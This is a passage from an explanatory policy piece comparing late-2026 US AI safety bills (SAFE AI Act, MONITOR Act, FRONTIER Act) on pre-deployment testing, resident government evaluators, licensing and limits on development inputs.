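Two US bills from late 2026, neither of which is law, would start official scrutiny at different points. On 19 November, three members of the House of Representatives outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. One of the three, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

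The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, including for internal use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that looked unacceptably dangerous.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. In an earlier piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

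Under both bills, officials or their delegates would mainly examine the model, but the SAFE AI Act would place them inside the company and have them start earlier. If a rule applied only at release, the imaginary company could finish its 90-day run, fine-tune the model and use it internally for months before anyone outside had to approve it. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before that internal use. Its evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants, who are on site every day and don't depend on the operator to tell them when something changes.

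The SAFE AI Act would also cover earlier stages of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs could presumably include computing power, in which case evaluators would need access to training records and chip logs as well as finished models. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

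A third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, also relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

US evaluators would have no right to enter a data centre in another country, so none of these bills would cover the contractor's copy once it was abroad. They could still make a later treaty easier to verify, because companies would already be keeping the records and some officials would know how to read them. That experience might take a while to build up, because although the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If algorithms improved threefold a year in the meantime, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 2 × 10²⁴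 by the time the evaluators started work.
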